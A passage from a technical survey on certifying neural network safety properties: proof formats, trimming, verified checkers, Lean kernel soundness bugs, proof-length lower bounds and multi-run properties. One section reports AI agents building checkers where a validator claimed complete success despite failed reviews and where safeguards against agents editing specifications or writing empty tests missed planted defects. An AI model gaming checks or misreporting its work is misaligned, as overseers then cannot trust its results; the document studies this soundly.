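| Checking time (seconds) | 66 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Compliance proved, of 180 | 82 | 107 | 104 | 96 |
| Out of memory | 57 | 0 | 11 | 20 |
| Out of time | 0 | 29 | 21 | 20 |
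| **CORA** | | | | |
| Vectors per proof | 49,202 | 15,200 | 8,820 | 11,550 |
| Verifier time (seconds) | 1,278 | 1,263 | 1,583 | 1,406 |
| Checking time (seconds) | 1,633 | 456 | 266 | 365 |
| Compliance proved, of 189 | 107 | 118 | 122 | 119 |

The original CORA proofs had far fewer vectors than the ACAS Xu proofs but took about 25 times as long to check, because the CORA network is larger and each vector has more entries. Checking a CORA proof also took longer than finding it. The greedy order gave the shortest proofs on both benchmarks, but it made the verifier 11% slower on ACAS Xu and 24% slower on CORA.

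No version is best on every measure. On ACAS Xu, simply removing unused lemmas eliminated all the memory failures and proved compliance for the most queries, although 29 queries then timed out. On a small wine-classification network in the same study, the proofs shrank by at most 37% and the number of solved queries did not rise.

Even the shortest proofs that one verifier found for the ACAS Xu networks may contain about 32 million numbers, more than six million times as many as a witness. Much shorter proofs may exist for the same networks.

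### Shortening a proof

Marabou records lemmas as soon as it deduces them, before it is clear whether they will be useful. To check a closed leaf, the checker uses only one bound for each variable, the upper bound if the variable's coefficient is positive and the lower bound if it is negative. When Marabou closes a leaf, it can therefore list the lemmas that supplied those bounds, the lemmas those depend on, and so on. After finishing a branch, it deletes every lemma from that branch that is not on any of these lists. This deletion accounts for most of the reduction in the table.

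The trimming step drops lemmas that a leaf can do without because of its slack, the amount by which the largest possible value of the leaf's sum falls below 0. Isac and colleagues give a toy example in which that value is −2 and one of the bounds comes from a lemma that lowered a variable's upper limit from 1 to 0. Without the lemma the sum can reach −1, which is still below 0, so the leaf does not need it. In the running example, the leaf with x ≥ 0 has a slack of only 1/4. Without the lemma b ≤ 0, b could be as large as 1, so the lemma has to stay.

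The greedy version starts with the lemmas that contribute least and drops as many as the slack allows, which gives each vector the fewest possible dependencies. At a leaf, the total contribution of the dropped lemmas must stay strictly below the slack. The published pseudocode also accepts a total equal to the slack, which would leave a sum of exactly 0 and no contradiction. The global version first tries to drop the lemmas that rely on the most other lemmas, since those other lemmas may then become unnecessary too.

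A leaf's Farkas vector often uses only some of the splits above it. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, points out that those splits can then never all hold together, so the verifier can record this with its certificate and use it to close other branches. The paper includes no experiments, so it is unclear how much work this would save.

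### What the auditor still has to trust

Even a small checker can make arithmetic errors. Marabou's checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point numbers, so rounding could make a sum that is really 0 look slightly negative. A checker that uses exact fractions avoids this risk. The supplier's vector may still come from a solver that rounds. In Marabou's form, any vector gives a valid sum, so a badly rounded one can only make the check fail. The textbook form requires the multipliers to cancel every variable exactly, so the supplier must first convert them to exact fractions.

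The checker program must also be correct. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, rewrote Marabou's checker in Imandra, a system for running programs and proving theorems about them. The central function is 15 lines long, not counting helper functions. They proved that whenever the checker accepts a proof tree, no assignment of values satisfies the query. Their proof is by induction on the tree, using the easy direction of the Farkas lemma at the leaves and the fact that the two sides of each split cover every case.

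Desmartin and colleagues tested the checker on 456 proofs, each smaller than five megabytes, from a vehicle-collision network with 137 ReLU units and a robot controller with 32. It accepted all of them, taking about 25 seconds per proof on the first network and 27 on the second. Marabou had needed less than six seconds to find each proof, and the unverified C++ checker took 0.003 and 0.03 seconds to check one. Desmartin and colleagues attribute some of the difference to exact arithmetic and some to data structures that make theorems easier to prove but programs slower. The checker gives the strongest guarantee, but it does not cover bound-tightening lemmas, which keep proof trees small, so they switched off the lemmas that depend on the ReLU function. Isac and colleagues list support for these lemmas as future work.

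Both checkers read a list of equations, ReLU units and starting bounds that Marabou built from the network file, not the file itself, and the soundness theorem covers only this list. If the conversion swapped two weights, the checker would accept a valid proof about a different network. An auditor can guard against this by rebuilding the equations with a separate program, a much simpler task than verifying the network. The equations also describe exact real arithmetic, and Isac and colleagues acknowledge that modelling the rounding of a particular implementation remains an open challenge.

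Finally, every proof relies on the theory in which it is written. Kang and Kim explain that for a safety claim the theory only has to be consistent. If it proved a false safety claim, that claim would have a counterexample. Checking a counterexample is a finite calculation, so the theory could also prove that the violation occurs, and it would contradict itself. Nobody seriously doubts the consistency of the arithmetic behind Farkas vectors. The theories behind general-purpose proof assistants are much richer, and none of them can prove its own consistency.

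### Checkers written by AI agents

Writing a verified checker takes experts a long time, and AI agents may be able to do much of the work. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026), agents running mostly on Claude Opus 5.5 wrote all the code and proofs, while a human reviewed only the specifications. The work targeted solvers for logical formulas and related search problems. For most certificate formats, the agents produced one checker in the proof assistant Isabelle and a faster one in Rust, which they verified with the tool Verus.

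Proof formats for logical formulas show how a longer certificate can be easier to check. The clauses (1) p or q, (2) p or not q, (3) not p or q, and (4) not p or not q cannot all be true. A proof of this in the LRAT format adds the clause "p" as step 5 and cites clauses 1 and 2, because if p were false, clause 1 would make q true and clause 2 would make it false. Step 6 cites 5, 3 and 4 and reaches a contradiction. An older format, DRAT, leaves out the citations, so the checker has to search for the clauses that justify each step.

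The checkers accepted certificates for all 3,726 queries that Verus generated while verifying 20 Rust packages, including the checkers themselves. Checking them took about as long as the original verification. The work also uncovered soundness defects in three existing proof checkers and five solvers, including z3, which Verus relies on.

One version of a checker passed verification but printed "verified" every time it rejected a proof, because the theorem covered its decision but not the message. Another component failed four of six independent reviews, although its own validator had reported complete success each time. Philipp also planted defects. The verified checker rejected all five forged certificates, but the tools meant to stop agents from editing specifications, hiding unproved steps or writing empty tests missed 11 of 14 planted defects until Philipp fixed the tools.

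The evidence comes from one author on one laptop, mostly using the author's own example programs, so it gives little indication of how the method would perform on other code. The method does not yet cover neural networks. Its certificates include Farkas steps with one fraction per constraint, but the programs that read the queries accept only the kinds of query that Verus produces.

### Soundness bugs in Lean

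Some researchers prefer to verify networks inside a general proof assistant. *TorchLean* (2026) does part of this in Lean, and includes a proof that interval bound propagation, which passes a range of inputs through the network one layer at a time, gives valid bounds. An auditor who relies on such a proof depends on Lean's kernel to check it, and the kernel had problems in 2026.

According to the release notes from Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin found the bug with help from OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, and version 4.32.1 fixed it on 22 July. A malicious program could exploit the bug only by running in the same process as the kernel, where it could already cheat in cruder ways. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool that Lean recommends for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

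The next bug was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers, produced with AI assistance. The proof had no unproved steps, and Lean accepted it because of a flaw in how the kernel handled certain nested data types. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a false statement, and the developers pushed a fix within an hour (*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*). Lean's notes for version 4.32.2 warn that this bug also worked against comparator. Days later, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026), sent to a security mailing list, described how a flaw involving nested types let the kernel accept 0 = 1 with no extra axioms and full checking enabled.

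Running a second checker written by other people is safer than relying on one, but a hostile supplier can study both. The independent kernel nanoda did not have the Collatz bug, but Kumar showed that a single forged proof could exploit both that bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. A later Lean release fixed another bug, and nanoda had also accepted the bogus proof that exploited it.

Another of the later bugs was subtle. The kernel stored pairs of expressions it had found equal and chained them together to infer new equalities. Its equality test sometimes misses a true equality, so its answer for a given pair could change from "no" to "yes" depending on earlier comparisons. A crafted input used this inconsistency to derive a false statement. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found the bug using the company's internal models and reported it.

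The Lean bugs are a reason to prefer the simplest checker that can do the job. A kernel like Lean's has to handle data types, recursion and a subtle notion of equality, while a checker for proof trees only adds fractions and compares them.

### The largest networks with checkable proofs

The largest network for which a verifier has produced complete proofs of compliance appears to be the digit classifier in the CORA experiments, with 1,750 ReLU units. It has about 575,000 weights and biases if its input is the usual 28 × 28 pixel image. Each proof rules out only one wrong digit for small changes to one image. Isac and colleagues included every benchmark from the verification competition on which the proof-producing version of Marabou scaled reasonably well, so this network was probably close to the tool's limit in late 2025. The formally verified checker in Imandra has so far been used on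 networks of at most 137 units.

Verifiers that do not have to produce proofs can do much more. Ladner and colleagues describe one leading tool, α,β-CROWN, which combines case splits with linear bounds computed on graphics processors. It supports convolutional networks and Transformers, the type of network behind language models. *TorchLean* does not yet reproduce α,β-CROWN's full optimisation and search inside Lean, though work on this continues.

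One way to narrow the gap is to prove the property for a smaller network instead. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes a proof in two parts. The first part shows that the small network complies, and the second shows that its possible outputs include all those of the original. A program builds the small network by merging units that have similar bounds and replacing their contribution to the next layer with an interval. The verifier first does a quick run without proofs, and attempts a proof only if that run finds no violation.

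The interval has to be narrow enough to avoid spurious violations. In the running example, suppose the program removes b and lets the value subtracted from a be anything between 0 and 1. At x = 1 the small network could then have a = 1 and c = 0, so a − c = 1, which breaks the limit of 1/4. The real network gives a − c = 0 there, so the violation is spurious, and the program has to restore b and try again. Elboher and colleagues expect merging to make proofs considerably smaller for larger networks, but have not yet implemented the complete method or measured any proofs.

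## Why proofs of compliance can be very long

Even after trimming, Marabou's proofs for the collision-avoidance networks averaged more than 50,000 vectors. Another format might give much shorter proofs. Complexity theory gives reason to expect that no format keeps every proof short, but the argument relies on an unproved conjecture and concerns only the worst networks. For particular formats, including trees of case splits, researchers have proved without any conjecture that some small networks have only enormous proofs.

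### The argument of Cook and Reckhow

Suppose a proof format has a sound, fast checker, and every compliant ReLU network has a proof in that format of length at most nᶜ. Take any unsatisfiable 3-CNF formula with m clauses and build Wurm's clause-counting network from it. No assignment satisfies all m clauses, so the network complies with "M is at most m − 1/2" and has a short proof of compliance. A fast procedure turns the formula into the network, so the same proof certifies that the formula is unsatisfiable.

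If every compliant network had a short proof of compliance, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short certificate. Unsatisfiability is coNP-complete, meaning that it is in coNP and every other coNP question reduces to it, so every coNP question would be in NP. Swapping "yes" and "no" gives the reverse inclusion, so NP would equal coNP. Cook and Reckhow published the logical version of this argument in 1979, showing that NP equals coNP exactly when some proof system has a short proof of every tautology. Conversely, if NP equalled coNP, the question "does this network comply?" would be in NP, and its certificates would be the short proofs.

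Most complexity theorists believe that NP and coNP differ, but nobody has proved it. A proof would also settle whether P, the class of questions that a program can answer in polynomial time, equals NP. If P equalled NP, a checker could decide compliance in polynomial time without a certificate.

Any claim that covers all possible methods therefore needs an unproven assumption. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) states, without such an assumption, that some families of networks force every complete verifier to take time exponential in the number of ReLU units. For networks with descriptions of ordinary length, this would imply that P differs from NP. The statement does follow from the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that deciding satisfiability of 3-CNF formulas takes exponential time in the worst case.

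If NP and coNP differ, then for each format and each exponent c, some compliant network has no proof of length nᶜ or less. The argument does not identify any of these networks, and they may change with the format. For example, a format can adopt any one true claim as an axiom, which gives that claim a one-line proof.

### A small network with only enormous trees

To get an unconditional result, we have to fix the proof rules. We use the proof trees described earlier, which split on one ReLU unit at a time, relax the remaining units to triangles, and close each leaf with a Farkas vector.

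Take an odd number n of inputs, each between 0 and 1, that add up to n/2. The network has one unit per input:

yᵢ = ReLU(2xᵢ − 1)
dᵢ = xᵢ − yᵢ
D = d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

If xᵢ is at most 1/2, the unit is inactive and dᵢ = xᵢ. Otherwise dᵢ = xᵢ − (2xᵢ − 1) = 1 − xᵢ. So dᵢ is the distance from xᵢ to the nearer of 0 and 1. The property to prove is D ≥ 1/4.

A person can prove the property in a few lines. Rounding every xᵢ to the nearer of 0 and 1 gives values that add up to a whole number, while the original values add up to n/2, which is halfway between two whole numbers. Rounding therefore changes the total by at least 1/2. It cannot change the total by more than D, so D is at least 1/2.

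The tree does much worse. The input to each unit lies between −1 and 1, so the upper side of its triangle is yᵢ ≤ xᵢ. Until the verifier splits unit i, the relaxation allows yᵢ = xᵢ, and so dᵢ = 0, for any xᵢ. After the split, dᵢ can be 0 only at xᵢ = 1 in the active branch and only at xᵢ = 0 in the inactive branch.

Suppose the verifier has made p units active and q units inactive at some leaf, with p and q both at most n/2. Set the inputs of the active units to 1 and those of the inactive units to 0, and spread the remaining n/2 − p over the inputs of the unsplit units. This fits because q is at most n/2. Every dᵢ is then 0, so D = 0 and the leaf's constraints have a solution. No Farkas vector exists, so the verifier has to split again. A leaf can close only when the verifier has made more than n/2 units active or more than n/2 inactive.

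Every branch therefore contains at least (n + 1)/2 splits, so the tree has at least 2 to the power (n + 1)/2 leaves. With 21 units, the tree has at least 2,048 leaves.

The exact minimum is much larger, at C(22, 11) = 705,432. The verifier has to continue until 11 of the 21 units share a phase, so the minimum is the number of ways a best-of-21 match can unfold if play stops once a player has won 11 games.

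A verifier can close a leaf with 10 units in the same phase, instead of 11, if it uses the assumed violation, D ≤ 1/4, to narrow each unit's range. Once 10 of the 21 units are active, their inputs must total at least 9.75, which leaves at most 0.75 for the other 11. None of those 11 inputs can reach 1, so their triangles shrink, and a few rounds of tightening close the leaf.

| Units | Fewest leaves, fixed ranges | Fewest leaves, ranges tightened with the assumed violation |
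|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 6 |
| 11 | 924 | 252 |
| 21 | 705,432 | 184,756 |
| 51 | about 5.0 × 10¹⁴ | about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| 101 | about 4.0 × 10²⁹ | about 1.0 × 10²⁹ |

The network is adapted from an integer program by Robert Jeroslow. An integer program is the problem of finding whole numbers that satisfy a list of linear constraints. Solvers use branch-and-bound, which splits on the possible values of a variable much as a network verifier splits on units. Dey, Dubey and Molinaro, in *Lower Bounds on the Size of General Branch-and-Bound Trees*, credit Jeroslow and Václav Chvátal with examples on which every tree that splits on one variable at a time has exponential size.

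### Shorter proofs from stronger rules

Integer programming also has rules that handle this example easily. Let pᵢ be 1 if unit i is active and 0 otherwise. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, explain that splitting on a unit is equivalent to fixing pᵢ. For the units above, the standard encoding is yᵢ ≤ pᵢ and yᵢ ≤ 2xᵢ − pᵢ. Since dᵢ = xᵢ − yᵢ, dᵢ is at least xᵢ − pᵢ and at least pᵢ − xᵢ.

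Let K be the sum of the pᵢ, which is the number of active units. Adding these inequalities over all units shows that K differs from n/2 by at most D. With 21 units, a violation (D < 1/4) would put K strictly between 10.25 and 10.75, where there is no whole number.

A proof can use this fact through a cutting plane, an inequality that every whole-number solution satisfies but some fractional ones do not. The Chvátal–Gomory rule produces cutting planes by rounding. If K is a sum of whole numbers and K ≤ 10.75, then K ≤ 10, and K ≥ 10.25 gives K ≥ 11. These two cuts contradict each other, and they replace 705,432 leaves. A verifier could also use a general split, which divides the problem on a whole-number combination of variables. Splitting on "K ≤ 10 or K ≥ 11" gives a tree with two leaves.

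Network verifiers do use cuts, though usually simpler ones. When a branch closes, the verifier of Zhou and colleagues records that the branch's combination of phases is impossible. For example, if 11 particular units cannot all be active, their pᵢ add up to at most 10. This cut then applies everywhere in the search. Such cuts consistently increased the number of properties the verifier could prove on a wide range of benchmarks, including on image classifiers too large for cuts from a general-purpose integer programming solver.

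Such cuts would help little on the 21-unit network. There are 705,432 of them, one for each group of 11 units and each phase, and setting every xᵢ and every pᵢ to 1/2 satisfies them all while keeping D at 0.

Weaker rules can make proofs longer. Suppose the checker knows only that the system belongs to some class, and accepts only labelled examples, meaning inputs with their correct outputs. The examples prove that the system computes the intended function if no other function in the class agrees with all of them. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis show in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) that for threshold circuits with at least two layers, whose gates compare weighted sums with fixed limits, allowing one extra gate can force the number of examples to be exponential in the number of input variables. The extra gate can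 recognise one particular input and change the answer there, so the examples may have to cover nearly every input where such a change is possible. They prove a similar result for Transformers. They also find that exponentially many examples are still needed if the auditor tolerates a polynomial number of mistakes. Tolerating a constant fraction of mistakes avoids this, but can leave exponentially many failures undetected.

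### Lower bounds for general splits and cutting planes

Some proofs remain long even with cuts and general splits. The early lower bounds for general splits used the cross-polytope, a region of the cube [0, 1]ⁿ. For every corner v of the cube, the distances |xᵢ − vᵢ| must add up to at least 1/2. Each corner violates its own constraint, so the region contains no point whose coordinates are all 0 or 1.

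If we drop the constraint for one corner, that corner becomes a solution, so every proof must use all 2ⁿ constraints. A leaf's Farkas vector never needs more than n + 1 of them, so the tree has at least about 2ⁿ/n leaves. Daniel Dadush and Samarth Tiwari proved this bound, and Dey and colleagues raised it to 2ⁿ with a simple proof. The stronger bound holds because each corner needs its own leaf. If two corners satisfied the same leaf's split conditions, their midpoint would too. The midpoint would also satisfy every cross-polytope constraint, because at least one of its coordinates is 1/2, so the leaf would have a solution and could not close.

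However, writing down the cross-polytope problem takes 2ⁿ constraints, so a proof with 2ⁿ leaves is polynomial in the length of the problem's description and is not long in the sense used here.

*Sub-Exponential Lower Bounds for Branch-and-Bound with General Disjunctions via Interpolation* (Gläser and Pfetsch, 2023) closes this gap with a program of modest length. Its variables describe a graph, a colouring of the graph with k − 1 colours in which neighbours always differ, and a clique, which is a set of k vertices all joined to one another. No graph has both such a colouring and such a clique, because the clique alone needs k colours.

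The proof converts any general-split tree for this program into a circuit that takes a graph and identifies which it lacks, the colouring or the clique. The circuit is not too much larger than the tree, and all its gates are monotone, meaning that raising an input never lowers the output. Pavel Pudlák had already proved that circuits of this type must be very large, so the tree must be very large too. If the program takes L bits to write down, the tree has at least about 2^(L^(1/12)) leaves, up to a constant factor in the exponent. The bound also covers Chvátal–Gomory cuts combined with ordinary splits, because general splits can imitate that combination.

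The growth is faster than any polynomial, but slow at practical sizes. For a program of 10¹² bits, L^(1/12) is only 10. The method also applies to less artificial problems. Gläser and Pfetsch show that random unsatisfiable formulas with clauses of length proportional to log n almost always need trees of size at least 2^(n^c) for some constant c > 0.

Nobody appears to have published a lower bound on proof length stated directly for the proof formats of neural network verifiers. The closest recent work, *A Witnessing Duality for ReLU Network Depth* (Myrisiotis, 2026), gives short proofs that integer-weight networks with too few layers cannot compute the maximum of many numbers. It includes no lower bound on proof length.

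The integer programming bounds carry over, using the same units as in the 21-unit example. Suppose an integer program in 0/1 variables has no solution. Its constraints become the network's input condition, each variable gets one unit, and the property is that D is greater than 0. A violation would be an input with D = 0, which would make every xᵢ 0 or 1 and solve the program, so the network complies. In a proof by contradiction, D = 0 forces xᵢ = pᵢ for every i, which leaves the ordinary linear relaxation of the integer program. A tree that splits on whole-number combinations of phases is then also a tree for the integer program, with the same number of leaves. So some networks with a single hidden layer have no short proof of compliance by general splits, whether or not NP equals coNP.

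### The limits of convex relaxations

Much of a verifier's speed comes from tight relaxations, which reduce the number of splits and, if tight enough, might remove the need to split at all. Researchers already knew that triangle relaxations, which treat each unit separately, cannot do this for all ReLU networks. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2026), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, extend the result to relaxations that treat several units together. Even when these relaxations can describe any finite group of units and layers as tightly as a convex region allows, they fail to prove some true properties.

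Even a relaxation that treats every group of 20 units together can miss the true minimum of the 21-unit network. Suppose it describes each group's possible values by the smallest convex region that contains them. When the input outside a group is 1/2, the 20 inputs in the group can be any arrangement of ten 0s and ten 1s, and all 20 distances are 0. The region also contains the average of these arrangements, because it is convex. In that average, every xᵢ is 1/2 and every distance is still 0. The same average works for every group, so the relaxation allows D = 0 and can't prove a lower bound above 0, although the true minimum is 1/2.

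Mao and colleagues also describe two remedies. One divides the input region into convex pieces, which is a form of case split. The other adds a polynomial number of specially designed ReLU units to the network, and works only for relaxations that treat several units together. The proof may still be long, because the relaxation itself may need an enormous number of inequalities. If every compliant network had a short proof of this kind that was quick to check, NP would equal coNP.

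### Claims that alignment is intractable

Some authors conclude from results like these that nobody can verify the safety of advanced AI. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) lists coNP-completeness among five "pillars of impossibility". The proof pairs a logical formula in m variables with a policy (a function from inputs to outputs) that acts safely exactly where the formula is true. The policy is therefore perfectly safe exactly when the formula is a tautology.

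The theorem assumes that the architecture is expressive enough to represent the formula. Yao defines expressiveness as the ability to realise any yes/no function on any m inputs, but the construction needs correct values on all 2ᵐ assignments. This difference does not matter for ReLU networks, because a network whose size in units is proportional to the formula's length can compute the formula.

The theorem also assumes that the tolerated error rate is below 2⁻ᵐ. Among 2ᵐ equally likely inputs, a single failure gives an error rate of 2⁻ᵐ, so this tolerance allows no failures. The theorem does not support Yao's argument that a tolerance of one in a billion is intractable for any sufficiently complex system. One in a billion is below 2⁻ᵐ only if m is at most 29, and then an auditor can test every input, since there are at most 537 million. For larger m, the theorem does not apply at that tolerance,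 and random tests can estimate the error rate if the auditor can sample inputs as they will occur in use.

Yao anticipates the objection that worst-case results may have little bearing on practice, and replies that capable systems actively search for edge cases, which effectively makes every deployment a worst case. This reply seems to confuse the worst input with the worst network. A safety property already covers every input, including any that a capable system might seek out. Worst-case hardness concerns the worst network an auditor might have to verify, and an ordinary trained network need not be that hard. The reply is stronger if whoever builds the network, possibly another AI system, wants verification to fail and can deliberately choose a hard one.

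Later papers make similar arguments with different assumptions. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites a proof by Ayushi Agarwal that checking a non-trivial alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard for feed-forward networks and undecidable for architectures that can run any program. Großmann acknowledges that these worst-case results do not make every restricted system or property hard to verify, but argues that they limit the prospects for a general procedure that could certify alignment in open-ended use.

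Großmann also cites a proof by Pascal Bergsträßer and colleagues that verifying even simple properties is EXPSPACE-complete for Transformers in which each attention head reads from a single position. EXPSPACE is the class of questions that a program can settle with an exponential amount of memory. If either the violations or the compliant cases always had short certificates that were quick to check, a polynomial amount of memory would be enough. Mathematicians have proved that it is not, so even a violation may have no short witness for these models, and this conclusion does not depend on any unproven assumption. The result does depend on inputs of unlimited length, whereas a deployed model has a fixed context window, which limits how long a violating input can be.

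Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no verifier can be at once infallible, complete and tractable. The argument involves undecidability because the verifier must handle every possible program, or a system that rewrites itself without limit. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that one fixed finite system is decidable in principle, and the obstacle the paper gives for that case is again the worst-case amount of computation. Certifying one frozen network for one written property is a narrower task than the theorems describe.

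*The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* (2025) claims that no form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model according to people's ratings of its answers, can be representative of human preferences, robust and computationally tractable all at once. The paper sets no numerical thresholds for when each of these would be good enough in practice. It also warns that developers might use computational intractability as an excuse for biased systems. It gives no bound on the length of a proof of compliance, because it is about producing a system, not proving something about a finished one.

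### Random noise and training for short proofs

The hard networks may depend on weights so finely balanced that ordinary training would never produce them. Smoothed analysis tests this idea by examining whether verification becomes easy on average over random noise that slightly changes every weight of a network an adversary has chosen.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that, even with random noise added to the network's parameters, no verifier that is always correct has polynomial expected running time for every base network, unless NP is contained in BPP (the class of questions that randomised programs can answer quickly with a small chance of error). The base weights lie between −1 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.0005. The result holds even for networks with one hidden layer.

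The usual reduction from satisfiability would fail under the noise, because the clause-counting network's outputs for a satisfiable formula and an unsatisfiable one may differ by only one unit, which small changes to thousands of weights can hide. Soltanalian instead starts from a theorem of Johan Håstad, which shows that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas whose clauses can all be true at once from formulas in which no assignment satisfies more than 90% of the clauses. The network's maximum output is one third of the largest number of clauses that an assignment can satisfy. With m clauses, the maximum is m/3 in the first case and at most 0.3m in the second, so a threshold halfway between them leaves a margin of m/60 on each side. The total effect of the noise also grows in proportion to m, but it stays within the margin with probability at least 1 − e^(−m/8).

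This theorem is about running time, but the same construction also suggests that proofs of compliance can be long. If compliant noisy networks usually had short proofs, a checker could draw the noise at random, and a supplier could then show that a formula belongs to the 90% group by sending a proof for the resulting network. Every coNP question would then have short certificates in a randomised sense, which complexity theorists consider nearly as unlikely as NP equalling coNP.

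Dey and colleagues prove that an exponential lower bound on the size of branch-and-bound trees with general splits still holds, with good probability, when Gaussian noise is added to the coefficients of the cross-polytope. Their proof doesn't depend on any conjecture. Neither result describes typical trained networks, and Soltanalian explicitly disclaims that reading. The adversary still chooses the base network, and the noise is small.

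Proofs for trained networks vary widely in length, and a large margin helps keep them short. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) found that properties that hold or fail by a large margin are easy to prove or disprove, while those with small margins are much harder. The 21-unit network, whose output D ranges from 0.5 to 10.5, fits this pattern. Proving that D is at least 0 takes no splits, but proving that it is at least 1/4 takes hundreds of thousands of leaves.

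A developer who needs a proof can also choose a network that has a short one. In the running example with units a, b and c, the value a − b is always x, so c always equals a. If the developer replaced c with a copy of a, the network would compute the same function, and proving that a − c is 0 would require no splits. The length of a proof therefore depends on how the network computes a function as well as on the function itself.

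Certified training is an automatic way to pursue this goal. The training program uses a relaxation to bound the network's worst possible output near each training example, and adjusts the weights to improve both that bound and the usual score. This favours weights for which the relaxation is tight, but usually lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs. Mao and colleagues suggest training methods designed for relaxations that treat several units together.

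The hardness theorems don't rule out training a network to have short proofs of compliance, because they let an adversary choose the network, and here the developer chooses it. But the developer must choose the property before training. If a network is trained so that small changes to an image provably don't change its label, a property that an auditor writes down later may still have only long proofs in the same format.

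## How many runs it takes to show a violation

Every witness of violation so far has been a single run, meaning one input to a network or one recorded session of an agent. A single run cannot show every violation. For example, a lender's network may treat two applicants differently because of their sex, although neither decision looks wrong by itself. A system can also violate a property without any finite number of runs showing it.

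### Safety and liveness

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, represent a run as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state forever if the program stops. A property P is a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if all its runs are in the set. P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning such that every infinite sequence starting with it is also outside P. The violation therefore happens at an identifiable point, and the auditor can stop recording there.

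P is a liveness property if every finite beginning of a run can be continued to a run in P. An example is "every request is eventually answered". A log that shows no answer a million steps after a request does not refute this property, because the answer could still arrive at the next step. With a deadline, as in "every request is answered within 100 steps", it becomes a safety property, and a log that shows 100 steps after a request without an answer is a witness of violation.

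Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For instance, "the program returns the right answer" combines the safety property "it never returns a wrong answer" with the liveness property "it eventually returns", and a log can show a violation only of the safety property.

An auditor who has both the program and the log can sometimes prove that an answer will never come. Suppose the program is deterministic, receives no further input, and is in the same state at steps 500 and 800, with no answer in between. It will repeat those 300 steps forever, so the program and the 800-step log together certify that no answer will come. This certificate may not be short, because the program may pass through all its states before repeating one.

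### Properties that compare runs

Whether a run satisfies a safety or liveness property depends on that run alone. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) models a system as the set of all its runs and defines a hyperproperty as the set of systems that a policy allows. Whether one run is acceptable can then depend on the system's other runs.

They call a hyperproperty k-safety, for a fixed number k, if every system T that violates it has at most k finite runs such that:

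- each of them is the beginning of some run of T, and
- every system that can produce all of them also violates the hyperproperty.

In the exact definition of a k-run property, the second condition means that the runs are enough by themselves to show a violation, whatever else the system does. When k is 1, the definition reduces to ordinary safety.

Their example for larger k is a system that splits a secret into k shares, all needed to reconstruct it, and outputs one share per run. The policy is that the system never outputs all k. With five shares, five runs can show a violation, but any four are consistent with a system that complies. If the policy covers secrets split into any number of shares, each violation can still be shown by a finite set of runs, but no fixed k is large enough for all of them.

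For other policies, no finite set of runs is enough to show a violation. Suppose the mean response time over all runs must be at most 1 second, and the auditor has recorded three runs that took 10 seconds each. If the system has only 27 other runs, all with instant responses, the mean is 1 second and the system complies.

A policy may also require certain runs to exist. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, choosing among the three unpredictably. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the possible outputs reveal nothing about it. If a programmer removes the first two choices, the program always outputs the secret. To show that the new program violates the policy, the auditor has to show that some run is missing, for example that the output is never 0 when the secret is 1, which is a claim about every run. Removing runs can never break a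 k-run property, but it breaks this policy, so the policy is not a k-run property for any k.

### One, two and three runs

A small scoring network illustrates the simplest k-run properties. It takes an applicant's debt d, between 0 and 4, and a number g that is 0 or 1 depending on the applicant's sex. It computes a risk score

s = d + g − 2 ReLU(d − 3),

and the lender refuses anyone whose score is above 2.5. Six of its outputs are:

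| | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| g = 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

One run is enough to refute the output bound "s is at most 3.5". For example, the run with d = 3 and g = 1 has a score of 4.

Monotonicity in d requires that the score never fall when debt rises. Wurm notes that regulation imposes rules like this in credit scoring and insurance pricing. With g = 0, the score falls from 3 to 2 as debt rises from 3 to 4, so these two runs are a witness. One run is never enough, because a monotone network that always gives the same score could also have produced it.

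Counterfactual fairness requires the decision to stay the same when only the protected input changes. At d = 2 the lender approves the applicant with g = 0 and refuses the one with g = 1. Non-interference is stricter and requires that a secret input have no effect on the output. If g is the secret and the score is public, the same two runs also violate it, since the scores are 2 and 3. If the lender refused only scores above 5, the network would satisfy counterfactual fairness but still violate non-interference.

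Convexity requires that the output at any point between two inputs never lie above the straight line joining their outputs. This matters when another program minimises the network's output, because every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum. With g = 0, the line from d = 2 to d = 4 has height 2 at d = 3, but the score there is 3, so the runs at these three inputs show a violation. Two runs are never enough, because a linear function can always match both, and linear functions are convex.

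An auditor who can read the weights may need fewer runs. At d = 3.5 the unit is active and the slope of s in d is 1 − 2 = −1, so one input and the weights are enough to show that s violates monotonicity.

### Verifying several runs at once

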